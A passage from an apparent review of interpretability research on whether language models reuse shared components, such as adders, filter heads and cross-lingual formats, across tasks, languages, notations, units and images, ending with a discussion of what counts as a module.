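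Two interventions on the reference tested whether the model uses the lookup feature there. Suppressing the feature changed the prediction, mostly through its effect on later features for the sum. Replacing it with the feature for two numbers ending in 9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998. This is strong evidence because the researchers could predict the new last digit from ordinary arithmetic (9 + 9 = 18). The evidence is weaker for the two tables, where the feature is active at the right place and a sum of 6 and 9 explains why.

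Little is known about how a model converts its input into the form that the shared addition operation uses. The months question names both quantities, but in the journal reference the model has to recognise that the next number is a year, recall when the journal began, and work out that it should add the volume number. Lindsey and colleagues leave open how the model decides to add and how it chooses which numbers to add, although the features for the founding year show where one of the numbers in the journal example comes from.

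Lindsey and colleagues also traced the features for 4 + 5 in the prompt "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", which the model correctly completes with 27. By default, these features push the model to answer 9. When other features indicate that the expression continues, they also start later steps that use 9 as an input to the multiplication. Lindsey and colleagues think this suggests a general strategy, in which the same lookup features feed different later steps depending on the context. Llama's treatment of 14 would fit this description, since its later layers output 14 after a sum but convert it to February after a question about months. Both models would then need some other signal to determine how the later layers use the number.

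### Picking items from a list

Language models also share operations other than arithmetic, such as filtering. In programming, a filter takes a list and a condition and keeps the items that meet the condition. Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, found attention heads that do something similar in Llama-70B, a much larger, 80-layer relative of Llama-3.1-8B.

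Suppose the model reads the list "Bus, Peach, Scooter, Phone, Pen" and then an instruction to find the fruit. In a filter head, the query at the last position represents the condition "is a fruit", and the keys at the earlier positions represent what kind of thing each item is. The key for "Peach" matches the query best, so the head attends to "Peach".

To test this, the researchers ran the model on one prompt that asked for a fruit and another that asked for a vehicle in a different list. They copied only the head's query from the fruit prompt into the vehicle prompt. The head's attention moved from the vehicle to the fruit in the new list. Changing one head was often not enough to change the model's answer, because other heads compensated. The researchers therefore searched for a set of heads to patch together. For each head, they set

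$$q = m\,q_{\text{source}} + (1-m)\,q_{\text{destination}},$$

where $m$ is 1 if the patch includes the head and 0 if it doesn't. They trained these switches to make the model choose the item that met the copied condition, with a penalty for using many heads. The search settled on 79 heads, fewer than 2% of those in the model.

With all 79 queries copied, the model's top-ranked item met the copied condition in 86% of 512 trials. Patching 79 random heads never produced this result, and patching the same number of heads from three types that other researchers had described did so at most 8% of the time.

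The researchers tested whether the query carried the condition or only the answer to the first prompt, such as "plum", which the head could match to a similar item. They copied queries from prompts whose lists contained nothing that met the condition. The patch still worked in 80% of trials, so the query must carry the condition itself. When they added the query for "fruit" to the query for "vehicle", the model chose a fruit or a vehicle in 65% of trials.

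In another experiment, the researchers copied the query and then swapped the keys of the matching item and an unrelated one. The model chose the unrelated item 78% of the time. The head therefore seems to compare a condition in the query with properties in the keys, and the two can come from different prompts.

#### How far the condition transfers

The 79 heads came from a search on types of object only. Sen Sharma and colleagues then used them with other kinds of condition.

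| Condition | Trials in which the copied condition took effect |
|---|---|
| Type of object | 86% |
| Person's profession | 84% |
| Country of a landmark | 58% |
| Person's nationality | 50% |
| Word that rhymes | 4% |

The middle rows suggest that the heads depend on facts added by earlier layers. Telling the model before the list to recall each person's nationality raised success on nationality from 50% to 63%, and a similar instruction raised success on landmarks from 58% to 67%. The keys can presumably match a condition only if the item's vector already contains the relevant fact. This is a kind of conversion in, because earlier layers add the meaning of "peach" or an actor's nationality to the item's vector, and the filter heads then read it. Sound and spelling don't seem to be available to the heads in this form. The heads also lost their usual attention pattern when the task was to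 count letters or put words in alphabetical order.

Language and list format made little difference. In Google's Gemma-27B, where the researchers repeated the main experiments, the copied condition took effect in 76% to 85% of trials for every pairing of English, Spanish, French, Hindi and Thai. It took effect in about 80% to 83% of trials when copied between single-line and bulleted lists. Smaller models also had these heads. In the version of Llama-3.1-8B that Meta trained to follow instructions, the success rate for types of object was 83%.

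The researchers also studied six tasks that require filtering but use the result differently. For each task, they found the filter heads, then stopped those heads from moving information from the list to the end of the prompt. They tested only prompts that the intact model answered correctly.

| Task | Heads disabled | Accuracy | Accuracy with random heads disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the matching item | 79 | 22.5% | 99.6% |
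| Choose its letter in a multiple-choice list | 45 | 0.4% | 100% |
| Name the first match | 81 | 13.1% | 97.3% |
| Name the last match | 145 | 9.2% | 99.4% |
| Count the matches | 64 | 89.8% | 99.2% |
| Say whether there is a match | 21 | 98.6% | 99.2% |

The four selection tasks depend heavily on the heads, but counting and checking for a match do not. The same division appeared when the researchers used heads found on one task to patch another. Heads found on one selection task generally worked on the others, with success rates of at least 70%, except for those found on the multiple-choice task. Heads found on selection tasks did not work for counting, although heads found on counting partly worked for selection. Patching had little effect on checking for a match, even with heads found on that task.

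Copying the condition between tasks worked a little less well than reusing the heads. It worked poorly for finding the first or last match, probably because the query in those cases mixes the condition with an instruction about which match to choose. So these tasks share the heads, but only partly share the format of the condition.

#### Two ways to filter

Whether the question comes before or after the list matters more than the prompt's language. When the question comes first, patching the filter heads' queries has almost no effect. Sen Sharma and colleagues suspected that the model then checks each item as it reads it and marks the ones that fit, so it doesn't need to compare the items with the condition at the end.

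They tested this by replacing each item's vectors with vectors for the same word from a neutral text, which would erase any mark. Accuracy fell to 46% when the question came first but stayed at 96% when it came last. In another test, they replaced all the items' vectors so that only one item, a wrong answer, carried a mark. When the question came first, the model consistently chose the marked item as long as the accompanying patch at the end of the prompt was in an early layer. When the question came last, the marks had little influence.

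Sen Sharma and colleagues compare this to lazy and eager evaluation in programming, where a program computes something either only when it needs it or in advance. So the same request can use the shared component or bypass it, depending on the order of the words. The two methods also overlap, since conditions copied from prompts with the question first still took effect in 40% of trials when the question in the other prompt came last.

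It is unclear whether the heads pass on the item they select, its position or both. When the researchers copied the heads' outputs from one prompt to another with the same items in a different order, the scores rose for both the item the heads had selected and the item now in its old position. The researchers consider the experiment somewhat inconclusive.

Some heads in GPT-2 small perform a simpler test, checking whether the current token has appeared before. Researchers first noticed such heads in sentences that repeat a person's name. *The Anxiety of Influence* (2026) compares three of them to Bloom filters, compact data structures that check whether an item belongs to a set and sometimes give false positives. The three heads also respond to repeated common words and random tokens. Their average attention to repeated words other than names is 2.8 times that of other heads known for detecting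 repeated names. This suggests that the three heads process a broad range of inputs, but attention alone doesn't establish what the model uses them for.

### Representing the task itself

A prompt can ask for a capital city with an instruction ("The capital city of Japan is") or with examples ("England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:"). Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) investigated whether a model represents the task the same way in both cases in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*. Their main results are for the instruction-following version of Llama-3.1-8B.

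Yang and colleagues translated each attention head's output into words, using the step the model normally applies at the end to choose its next token. Some heads produced words that describe the task. For both capital-city prompts, head 25 of layer 16 produced "cities" and similar words, although the version with examples never uses the word "city". For antonyms, another head produced "opposite". They call these lexical task heads. Under their fairly loose definition, a head qualifies if at least one of its top ten words is in a list of terms describing the task for at least 10% of the prompts of a given style.

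They found the heads separately for instructions and for examples, using prompts that the model answered correctly. Over 17 tasks, the two sets overlapped by 73% on average. The same heads could still do different things in the two styles, so the researchers also patched them. They recorded the heads' average output on one style of prompt, scaled it up, and put it into a bare prompt such as "Japan:", which doesn't specify a task. The model then named the capital more often. Outputs from instructions and from examples had similar effects, which suggests that both styles lead to a common representation of the task.

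As a control, Yang and colleagues took the outputs from a related task, such as naming a country's currency. These did not help the model name capitals as much, even though the two tasks use some of the same heads. So the patch transfers information about a specific task and doesn't just make the model more likely to answer. The effect ranged from about 10% of the performance on some tasks to 90% on others. They conclude that these heads are only part of how the model represents a task. Earlier work had found other heads that represent tasks, and these mostly differ between instructions and examples.

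The task heads seem to determine which fact about Japan the model gives as its answer, but a different group, which the researchers call retrieval heads, brings up the facts. When the researchers strengthened the task heads, more retrieval heads produced the right answer. The task heads may also explain some of the model's mistakes. In one prompt, the examples paired Siri with Apple and Hwasong-6, a missile, with North Korea, and then asked about the Bluesmobile, a car from a film. The model answered "America" instead of "Dodge". The missile example could illustrate either a product's maker or its country, and such ambiguous prompts activated the heads for the maker more weakly and those for the country more strongly.

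Yang and colleagues traced what happens after the conversion more fully than the conversion itself. They expect the model to detect the task differently in the two styles, since an instruction names the task and examples only imply it. Their method finds only representations that translate into words, so it would miss a task represented in any other form.

They warn that a head that serves several tasks may not work the same way in each. Head 25 of layer 16 produces "cities" when the task is to name a capital, but "companies" when the task is to name the maker of a product. This could still be one operation, if the head always writes the kind of answer that the prompt requires, or it could be two separate associations that happen to use the same head. The control with currencies can't distinguish these possibilities, because the head's output would differ between tasks in either case. A direct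 test would change the input to the head and check whether "cities" becomes "companies" in a predictable way, much as Lindsey and colleagues changed one pair of final digits into another.

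## Are languages, notations, units and images converted into a common format?

Llama-3.1-8B can use its adder on months because it first turns them into numbers. Other inputs can also take several forms with the same meaning. A sentence can be in French or English, 570 can be written as 5.7 × 10², and a question can refer to a photograph or to a description of it. If a model's middle layers represent these versions in a single format, later components need to learn each operation only once. There is good evidence of a single format for languages that are common in the training data. The evidence is mixed for code and number notation, and mostly against a single format for units and images.

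### Languages

In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) proposed that language models convert different kinds of input into one shared space in their middle layers, compute there, and convert the result back in their last layers. The name comes from a neuroscience theory in which a hub in the brain combines information from "spokes" such as sight and hearing.

They tested this with 5,260 English sentences and their professional Chinese translations. Similarity scores between activations mean little on their own, so they checked whether a sentence was closer to its translation than to an unrelated sentence:

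$$\mathrm{sim}(h_{\text{en}},\, h_{\text{zh}}) > \mathrm{sim}(h_{\text{en}},\, h'_{\text{zh}}).$$

Here $h_{\text{en}}$ is the activation at the end of the English sentence, $h_{\text{zh}}$ the one at the end of its translation, and $h'_{\text{zh}}$ the one at the end of some other Chinese sentence. On average, translations were closer than the other sentences in all four models tested, mostly in the middle layers. Llama 2 and Llama 3 learned mainly from English text, Baichuan 2 mainly from Chinese, and BLOOM from a fairly balanced mixture of languages.

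A sentence and its translation might produce similar activations just because they share a topic. Wu and colleagues ran a stricter test within English. They compared the activations for sentences such as "Eleanor sold Evelyn the cake" with those for a logical notation of who did what to whom, and with those for the same notation with the two names swapped. The sentences' activations were more similar to those for the correct notation, except in BLOOM, which did little better than chance.

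#### Neutral or English?

A shared format could be neutral, so that the concept "small" has the same representation in every language and no language is easier to convert into or out of the format. It could also be biased toward one language, with the shared representation of "small" closest to the English word.

Wu and colleagues investigated this with the logit lens, which applies the model's final prediction step to the activation $h_\ell$ at an earlier layer:

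$$p(\text{token}\mid h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}(O\,h_\ell),$$

where $O$ is the matrix that the model uses for its final predictions, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. When Llama 3 read 1,000 passages from Chinese Wikipedia, the logit lens favoured the English translation of the next word over the Chinese word between layers 17 and 31, out of 32. In Baichuan 2, the pattern reversed, and English text produced activations closer to Chinese words. In BLOOM, neither language dominated, and the nearest tokens were mostly symbols with no clear meaning.

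Results from BLOOM suggest that a model can use a shared format that doesn't resemble any language. The logit lens can express an activation only as a token, so it would show even a neutral concept as the nearest word. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact* (2026) tests for this problem by checking whether different probes for a model's internal language agree on the same activations. It also tracks the estimates through training, since they should change systematically if they reflect the model rather than the probe.

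Lindsey and colleagues avoided the logit lens by tracing features in Claude 3.5 Haiku as it gave the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features they had classed as multilingual, 20 were active in all three languages, but only 10 influenced the answer enough to appear in all three simplified traces. The researchers then changed one part of the computation at a time:

- They replaced the features for "antonym" with features for "synonym" from an English prompt, and the model gave a synonym of "small" in the language of each prompt.
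- They replaced the features for "small" with features for "hot", again from English, and the model gave the opposite of "hot" in each language.
- They replaced the features that track the language, and the same answer came out in a different language.

This is strong evidence for a common format, because features from one language produced predictable answers in the others. However, the synonym swap required six times the features' natural strength, though it began to work at about four times in every language. The tracing also misses part of the step from "small" to "large", because the antonym features seem to act by changing attention patterns, which the method doesn't capture.

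However, the multilingual features for "large" had a stronger direct effect on the English word than on its translations, which depended more on features specific to the output language. Lindsey and colleagues describe the representation as multilingual, with English as the default output.

They also measured how many features were active on both a paragraph and its translation, as a share of the features active on either. The first and last layers were highly specific to each language, and the middle layers overlapped most. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the proportion of features shared between languages is more than twice as high in Haiku as in a smaller model. The increase was especially large for pairs with different scripts, such as English and Chinese. This comparison covers only two models, so size may not be the only reason for the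 difference.

Studies of models that researchers can inspect freely support the same view. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained models on different mixtures of languages and found highly similar features across languages, with language-specific decoding in later layers. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) extends this finding to grammatical number, gender and tense in Llama 3 8B and Aya-23-8B. Removing only the multilingual features reduced the accuracy of classifiers for these concepts to near chance across languages.

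In a shared space, each language can affect where the others' concepts lie. *Double Trouble* (2026) compared models trained on English alone with models trained on English and a second language. In all 32 comparisons, adding the second language moved English concepts, such as "wedding dress", further than changing the random seed did.

#### Patching a concept between languages

*When Meanings Meet* (Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues, 2026) studies when the shared format appears during training, using a patching test introduced by Dumas and colleagues. For example, a prompt asks the model to translate the Estonian word for "skirt" into French. The researchers average the activations from prompts that translate "mill" between other languages. From a middle layer onwards, they replace the activations at the end of the Estonian word with this average. If the model then writes "moulin",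 the French for "mill", the average must represent the concept in a form that French output can use.

One study patched averaged activations into EuroLLM, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, using 256 pairs of concepts at 26 points in the model's training. In the main test, the averages came from dozens of language pairs without English, and the outputs were in English, Russian or Chinese. For most language pairs, from early in training, the patched model produced the new concept at least as accurately as the unpatched model translated it.

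Activations from prompts that copied English words worked best at first when the output was English. For Chinese and Russian output, they did no better than the average over other languages. If the model had first built an English format and attached the other languages later, the English activations should have had an advantage with Chinese and Russian output too.

Alignment with the shared format depended on the output language. Patching helped most when the output was English, which made up half of the data for the first 90% of training. It helped less for Chinese (3–4% of the data) and least for Russian (2–3%). In the last 10% of training, the developers added translations between many languages, not just to and from English, and ordinary translation improved, especially for languages with less data.

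Körner and colleagues also had native speakers check the patched outputs, and found that some of the apparent gains were not better translation. The French "avocat" can mean "avocado" or "attorney", and patching switched the model's answer from "avocado" to "attorney", the expected answer. Averaging over many languages removes an ambiguity that exists only in French. Patching also stopped the model from copying the French "tour" into English, where the right answer was "tower". The experiments cover only single nouns, so they provide no evidence about whole sentences.

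### Prose, mathematics and code

Translations between human languages share grammar and patterns of use. A Python function and an English sentence have much less in common, but Wu and colleagues found some signs that models link code to English. After a comma in a Python list, Llama 2's middle layers favoured the word "and", which is how an English list might continue, and only its last layers favoured the code that came next. Wu and colleagues also used English words to change the code a model produced. The Python function "range" can take just an end point or both a start and an end. Adding the difference between the vectors for "start" and "end" made the model switch from one argument to two in up to 67% of 159 cases.

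If code models convert everything into one form, researchers disagree on which one. Earlier work based on geometry found C# or Go to be the most central programming language. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) contrasts this with evidence from behaviour and training that favours Python.

Yuan and Su (2026), in *Beyond Language*, compared prose, code and mathematical notation more systematically. They wrote out 18 reasoning concepts, such as set intersection and modus ponens (if P then Q; P; therefore Q), in English, Chinese, French, Python, mathematical notation and a structured list of steps, and tested five models on them. A probe trained to recognise the concepts in one form could often recognise them in another. For Llama-3.1-8B, its accuracy was 54%, compared with about 6% for guessing. But the models' activations were organised much more by form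 than by concept.

To test whether the forms are interchangeable, Yuan and Su replaced the activation at the end of a text with the activation for the same concept in another form, and counted how many of the model's ten most likely next tokens stayed the same. Across the five models, 65–73% stayed the same when English replaced mathematical notation, but only 16–22% did when English replaced Python. They concluded that the main divide is between forms that describe reasoning and forms that give a procedure.

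Their own figures for Chinese don't fit this well. When English prose replaced Chinese prose, only 27–50% of the top tokens remained. In every model, this was a smaller share than for mathematical notation, even though the Chinese and English texts were both prose. The score may depend heavily on what usually follows each kind of text, such as a Chinese character after a Chinese sentence or a line break after code. Each text already states its conclusion, so the model has no answer to work out, and its next token may reveal little about its reasoning.

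Yuan and Su also looked for a small subspace that holds the concept. They averaged the activations for each concept over all six forms and took the ten directions along which these averages varied most. Then they patched activations between forms along only those directions.

| Part of the activation replaced | Top ten next tokens that stayed the same |
|---|---|
| Ten random directions | about 99% |
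| Ten directions that separate the concepts | 90–96% |
| Ten directions with the most variation overall | 60–74% |
| The whole activation | 44–56% |

Random directions score best because the two texts express the same concept, so a patch that changes nothing can score as well as a successful transfer. Removing the ten concept directions did change the models' predictions, so they carry some information, but in Llama-3.1-8B the change was only about a twentieth as large as the change from removing five directions that separate the forms.

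Yuan and Su's results show that probes can detect some concepts across forms, but not that the models convert prose, mathematics and code into one format for reasoning. A more informative test would patch one concept into another and predict the new output, as Feucht and colleagues did between sums and months.

### Number notation

Different notations for the same number should be an easier case, because their value is exactly the same. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (Yuchi, Du and Eisner, 2026) tested language models on questions such as "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?" The models made no mistakes when both numbers were in the same notation, but most did poorly when the notations differed.

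The researchers trained probes to estimate each number's size, on a logarithmic scale, from the activations at its last token. One linear probe worked for both notations. In Mistral 7B, its typical error was about 2.3% on simple generated questions, but 19% on numbers in scientific papers. A second kind of probe used the activations at the end of the question to predict which of the two numbers was larger.

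| Model | Model's own answers | Probe for the larger number |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 50.0% | 96.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (instruction-following) | 55.1% | 94.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.0% | 98.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 94.2% | – |

Guessing between two choices gives 50% accuracy. So the smaller models' activations contained the right comparison, but their answers rarely reflected it. Mistral 7B almost always named the second number.

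It's unclear whether decimals and scientific notation share a format. A linear probe trained on both could predict a number's size by using one set of directions for decimals and another for scientific notation. A probe trained only on decimals explained 56% of the variation in size when tested on scientific notation, compared with over 99% for a probe trained on both. A probe trained only on scientific notation explained 34% when tested on decimals. These results suggest that the overlap is only partial, but they don't rule out a common format, because the probes may have fitted details of the one notation they were trained on. There is stronger evidence for a common format in Llama's number circles, since probes trained only on sums found the same circles in questions about months, which is a harder test.

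Fine-tuning raised the models' average accuracy from 57% to 92%. Adding the comparison probe's error to the training objective raised it to 95%, although Llama-3.1-8B did slightly worse. Models also gave better answers when probes trained on their first three layers performed better. Yuchi and colleagues suggest that an accurate representation of size may form too late in the network for the comparison to use it.

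Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *The Representational Geometry of Number*, compared how models represent the numbers 1 to 9 across tasks such as counting, comparing, adding and naming the next number. In a mathematical version of Qwen2.5, the representations for two tasks mostly occupied different directions, with an overlap below 0.2 out of 1. Yet the numbers kept nearly the same arrangement in each task. A linear transformation could map most tasks' representations onto each other, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.90. The researchers reported a shuffled baseline for the arrangements but not for these correlations, which could be high partly because the mapping is flexible and there are only nine numbers.

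Hu and colleagues also found that digits and number words occupy separate regions but have similar, roughly parallel arrangements. This is not enough for a shared module, because an MLP neuron reads one fixed direction and can't read the same arrangement in two places unless another component moves one onto the other.

A result that looks like a common format could still come from separate regions arranged in parallel. Wu and colleagues took equations such as "4=1+3" and, just before the model wrote the 3, added the difference between its activations for the words "two" and "three". With strong enough steering, the model wrote 2 in over 90% of cases and then added "+1" to make the equation correct. The step from "three" to "two" would work on digits even if they lay in a different region from words, as long as both regions were arranged in the same way.

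### Units

To compare 110 cm with 1.2 m, a person would normally convert one measurement and compare 1.1 with 1.2. In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) investigated whether models do the same. They tested five base models and two instruction-following models from the Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families on lengths and weights in metric and imperial units.

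They defined how far apart two quantities are as

$$\text{margin} = (\log r_1 - \log r_2) + (\log s_1 - \log s_2),$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the numbers and $s_1$ and $s_2$ the sizes of their units. For 110 cm and 1.2 m, the number part is about +1.96 and the unit part is −2. The margin is −0.04, so the second quantity is slightly larger.

A model can calculate the margin between two quantities in two ways. It can convert each quantity to a common scale, $\log r + \log s$, and subtract. Or it can compare the numbers, compare the units, and combine the results, without converting either quantity. Both methods are exact if each step is exact, so correct answers alone don't show which one a model uses.

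All the models did well when the margin was large and much worse when it was close to zero. A model that converted imprecisely would show the same pattern, so Sasaki and colleagues fitted simple linear formulas to predict how strongly a model preferred one quantity over the other. The table gives the share of variation in Qwen3-4B's preferences that each formula explained for metric lengths. Close comparisons have a margin of at most 0.2 in either direction.

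| Information in the formula | All comparisons | Close comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| The exact margin | 0.690 | 0.022 |
| Each quantity on a common scale | 0.692 | 0.035 |
| Exact differences between numbers and between units | 0.712 | 0.063 |
| Only which number is larger and which unit is larger | 0.817 | 0.763 |

When two quantities in different units are close, one must have the larger number and the other the larger unit, as with 110 cm and 1.2 m. In these cases, two yes-or-no facts predict the model's preference far better than the exact sizes do. The researchers therefore describe the method as a set of heuristics, much like the rules others found in arithmetic. The model's errors are systematic, not just noise in a conversion.

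They then used distributed alignment search, the method that Feucht and colleagues used on Llama. They trained one subspace to hold the difference between the numbers and another to hold the difference between the units, then replaced the contents of each with those from a different prompt. If the numbers come from a prompt with 300 and 2, their difference is about +2.2, and if the units come from a prompt with millimetres and metres, their difference is −3. The total is negative, so the model should choose the second quantity, regardless of the original prompt.

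These patches predicted the model's choice better than patches for two converted quantities at every layer reported, and the pattern held across models, unit systems and prompts. But the patches for converted quantities also worked better than chance, so the models may form a weak common scale. The two descriptions are hard to separate completely because both give the same right answer. The main experiment also locates the information less precisely than the work on Llama, since it used 512 dimensions for each difference, compared with at most 16 for each variable.

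### Images

Wu and colleagues extended the semantic hub idea to models that accept images as well as text. These models cut an image into patches and process each patch like a token. In two of them, an image's activations were closer to those of its own caption than to those of other captions. The researchers then showed one model, Chameleon, images with two colours and replaced the activations for one colour with the vector for a different colour word. The model tended to report the new colour. Using two colours let them check that the replacement had not simply made the model more likely to name the new colour everywhere.

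In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) examined whether models use the same components for a task when it is given as an image instead of text. They built text and image versions of five tasks: addition (with a problem such as "56 + 14" typed or drawn on a white background), counting objects, finding an object's colour from its position, recalling a fact about a person or landmark, and judging the mood of a scene. They tested three models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, all of which usually did better on the text versions.

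For each version, they estimated how much every attention head and MLP neuron affected the answer, and took as the circuit the smallest set of top-ranked components that preserved over 80% of the model's performance. They divided each circuit by position in the prompt and measured how much the text and image circuits overlapped, on a scale where 0% is the overlap expected by chance and 100% means they are identical. The overlap averaged 18% overall. They also put components from one version's circuit into the other's to see whether it still worked.

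| Part of the prompt | Overlap | Does the circuit work after swapping? |
|---|---|---|
| The image, or the text that replaces it | near 0 | No |
| The question | 12% | Yes |
| The last position, which produces the answer | 38% | Yes |

The question was the same text in both versions, but the two circuits that processed it shared few components. Since the circuits still worked after swapping, Nikankin and colleagues suggest that different components do the same job there. Overlap alone can therefore understate sharing, because the method selects one sufficient set of components when others would work as well. The two tests agree for the image itself, where the components that process a picture overlap little with those that process the equivalent text, and neither set can replace the other.

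The image activations became more like the text activations in later layers, but mostly after the model had already passed information from the image to later positions. If the conversion works but finishes too late, supplying its result earlier should help. In a method they call back-patching, the researchers ran each image through the model, recorded its activations in the later layers, and put them into earlier layers on a second run.

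Accuracy on the image tasks rose by 4.6 percentage points on average, closing about 32% of the gap with text. The gains ranged from 0.3 points for one model on factual recall to 17.8 for another on judging mood. Because a second run gives the model more processing whatever the input, the researchers also back-patched the text versions, and the gain was smaller in about 79% of cases. This supports the idea that timing matters, although they chose the best pair of layers for each case, which makes the gains look somewhat larger.

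Copying a sum from a picture into a typed problem would directly test whether both use the same adder, but the study did not do this. The colour results for Chameleon show that the model converts some visual information into a form that words can replace, but to add two numbers from a picture, the model must also read them in time for the adder to use them.

### When conversion succeeds

Conversion succeeds most clearly when a model can store the association word by word, as with August and 8, or the French "petit" and the concept "small". Early layers can learn these links, which are the same wherever the word appears. To convert 110 cm or 5.7 × 10², the model has to combine several tokens by calculation, and to convert a picture it has to recognise what many patches show together. These conversions take more layers, so they are more likely to finish after the component that needs the result.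 The best evidence for this explanation is the back-patching experiment, in which moving the result to an earlier layer improved the answers.

Training data also affects which conversions a model learns. The Russian and Chinese nouns EuroLLM had seen hardly differed in kind, but output languages with more data gained more from the shared format. Rough comparisons may be good enough that models have little pressure to convert units. The models in Sasaki and colleagues' study failed mainly when quantities were close, and such comparisons are probably uncommon in ordinary text.

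A model can also convert an input into a common format for one task but not for another. For example, the filter heads in Llama-70B can pick out a fruit in several languages but not a word that rhymes.

A model that can't finish a conversion in one pass through its layers may still be able to do it by writing it out. Sasaki and colleagues looked at sample answers from a version of Qwen3-4B trained to reason step by step before answering. The model often wrote out correct unit conversions, sometimes in both directions, though for easy comparisons it could still rely on one quantity being obviously larger.

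## When is a shared component a module and not just general machinery?

A language model uses some of its parts for almost everything it does. The first layers, for example, turn tokens into vectors that all later layers depend on. The model uses these layers for questions about months and plain sums, but also for recipes and poems. The 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B look more like a module, because all the tasks known to share them need addition. But "module" has several meanings, and these neurons fit some better than others.

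### Connections, functions and subjects

One meaning of "module" concerns how strongly parts interact. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon called a system nearly decomposable if interactions are strong within its parts and weak between them. In one of his examples, thick walls separate the rooms of a building, and thin partitions separate the cubicles within each room. The air in a room soon reaches an even temperature, while differences between rooms last much longer. Over a short period, one can therefore study each room by itself.

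The same idea applies to a neural network if we treat its neurons as points and its weights as links of different strengths. A standard score for dividing a network into groups $X_1, X_2, \dots$ is the normalised cut,

$$\sum_i \frac{W(X_i,\ \text{rest of the network})}{W(X_i,\ \text{whole network})},$$

where $W$ adds up the strengths of the links between a group and the part named. A low score means that few strong links leave the groups.

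It would be hard for a shared adder to meet this standard, because it needs connections to the parts of the network that supply months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers, and to the layers that turn a sum into an answer. Llama's adder does have a narrow output, since a subspace of at most 16 of the residual stream's 4,096 dimensions carries the sum. But every layer reads from the same stream, so you probably couldn't pick out the 28 neurons as a separate cluster from the weights alone.

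Most interpretability research uses "module" for a part with a distinct function, however well connected it is. Csordás and colleagues used weight masks to look for this kind of module and found two that did the same job.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor used "module" in a different sense in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). A Fodor module handles one subject, such as spoken sentences, and draws on a limited stock of information. The Müller-Lyer illusion illustrates this limit. Two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, and knowing from measurement that they are equal doesn't change how they look.

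Fodor contrasted these "vertical" faculties with "horizontal" ones, such as memory, which would do the same job on any subject. Llama's adder is horizontal because it specialises in one operation and applies it to several subjects. That makes it nearly the reverse of a Fodor module, and a circuit that handled only calendar questions would come closer. The adder does resemble a Fodor module in one way. It produces 14 during a question about months, although no month has that number, so it seems unaffected by the fact that the answer must be a month.

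### What overlap between circuits can show

Two tasks that use the same components do not necessarily share a function. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) made an influential early argument for shared function based on component reuse in GPT-2 Medium. In one task, the model has to supply a missing name, such as "Anna" after "Anna and Tom went to the shop. Tom gave a book to". In the other, it reads a list of three objects with their colours and has to give the colour of one. GPT-2 Medium always gives the right name a higher probability than the other name, but it gets only 49.6% of the colours right.

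The researchers traced both circuits backwards from the answer with path patching, which replaces a head's output with its output on a different prompt but lets the change reach only chosen later components. In both tasks, some heads detect that a word has appeared before, and "mover" heads copy a word from the prompt into the answer. The steps between differ. In the names task, inhibition heads make the mover heads attend less to the repeated name. In the colours task, another group of heads directs the mover heads' attention to the object in question.

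When Merullo and colleagues took the most important 2% of heads for the colours task and the names task, the two circuits had 25 of 32 heads in common, or 78%. Other circuits overlapped with these two much less. The circuit for giving a plausible end year for a war shared only 4 of its 18 components with the colours circuit and 3 with the names circuit. The circuit for a task about capital cities shared 4 of its 16 with each.

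Their intervention is better evidence than the 78%. In the colours task, the inhibition heads were active but didn't help, because they spread their attention over all the colours. The researchers forced these three heads to attend to the two wrong colours, and did the same with a "negative mover" head, which lowers the probability of whatever it attends to. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, with no new mistakes.

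Part of this gain is unsurprising, because the researchers gave the model information about which colours were wrong. Pointing the negative mover head at wrong answers was bound to help, and changing that head alone raised accuracy to 78.1%. The inhibition heads are more interesting because they work mainly through other heads. Changing them raised accuracy to 81.5%. The mover heads then paid less attention to the wrong colours and contributed roughly three times as much to the right answer. This is the effect expected from the names task, so the inhibition and mover heads seem to work together in the same way on both tasks.

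In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024) compared more tasks in a more controlled setting. They trained a transformer with about 58 million parameters on ten operations that edit strings of symbols, such as copying a string, reversing it or swapping its first and last symbols. For each operation, they then trained a mask that kept as few activations as possible and replaced the rest with their averages, without changing the network's output.

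Most pairs of circuits had an overlap between 0.20 and 0.30, which is the number of activations in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. Some overlap would occur by chance. The largest circuit keeps 39% of the activations, and two random sets of that size would have an overlap of

$$\frac{0.39^2}{2\times 0.39 - 0.39^2} \approx 0.24.$$

Smaller circuits would overlap less by chance, so the same figure means more for them.

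Mondorf and colleagues also ran each circuit on the other operations, and circuits with more overlap did not always do better. The circuits for reversing, swapping and shifting a string had some of the highest overlaps, 0.36 to 0.42, yet they did worse on other operations than the remaining circuits did. The circuit for copying was the smallest, and the others contained most of it. Three larger circuits could copy strings, but the copy circuit could not perform their operations. This is consistent with the larger circuits using copying as a step, although the researchers leave that question open.

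They also combined circuits by keeping every activation that either one kept. Neither the circuit for repeating a string nor the one for reversing it could do "echo", which copies a string and doubles its last symbol. The combined circuit got 78% of echo examples right. But the reversing circuit, which got 96% of reversals right by itself, got only 45% right when combined with the swapping circuit. A combined circuit keeps more of the network than either part, which may explain some of the new abilities.

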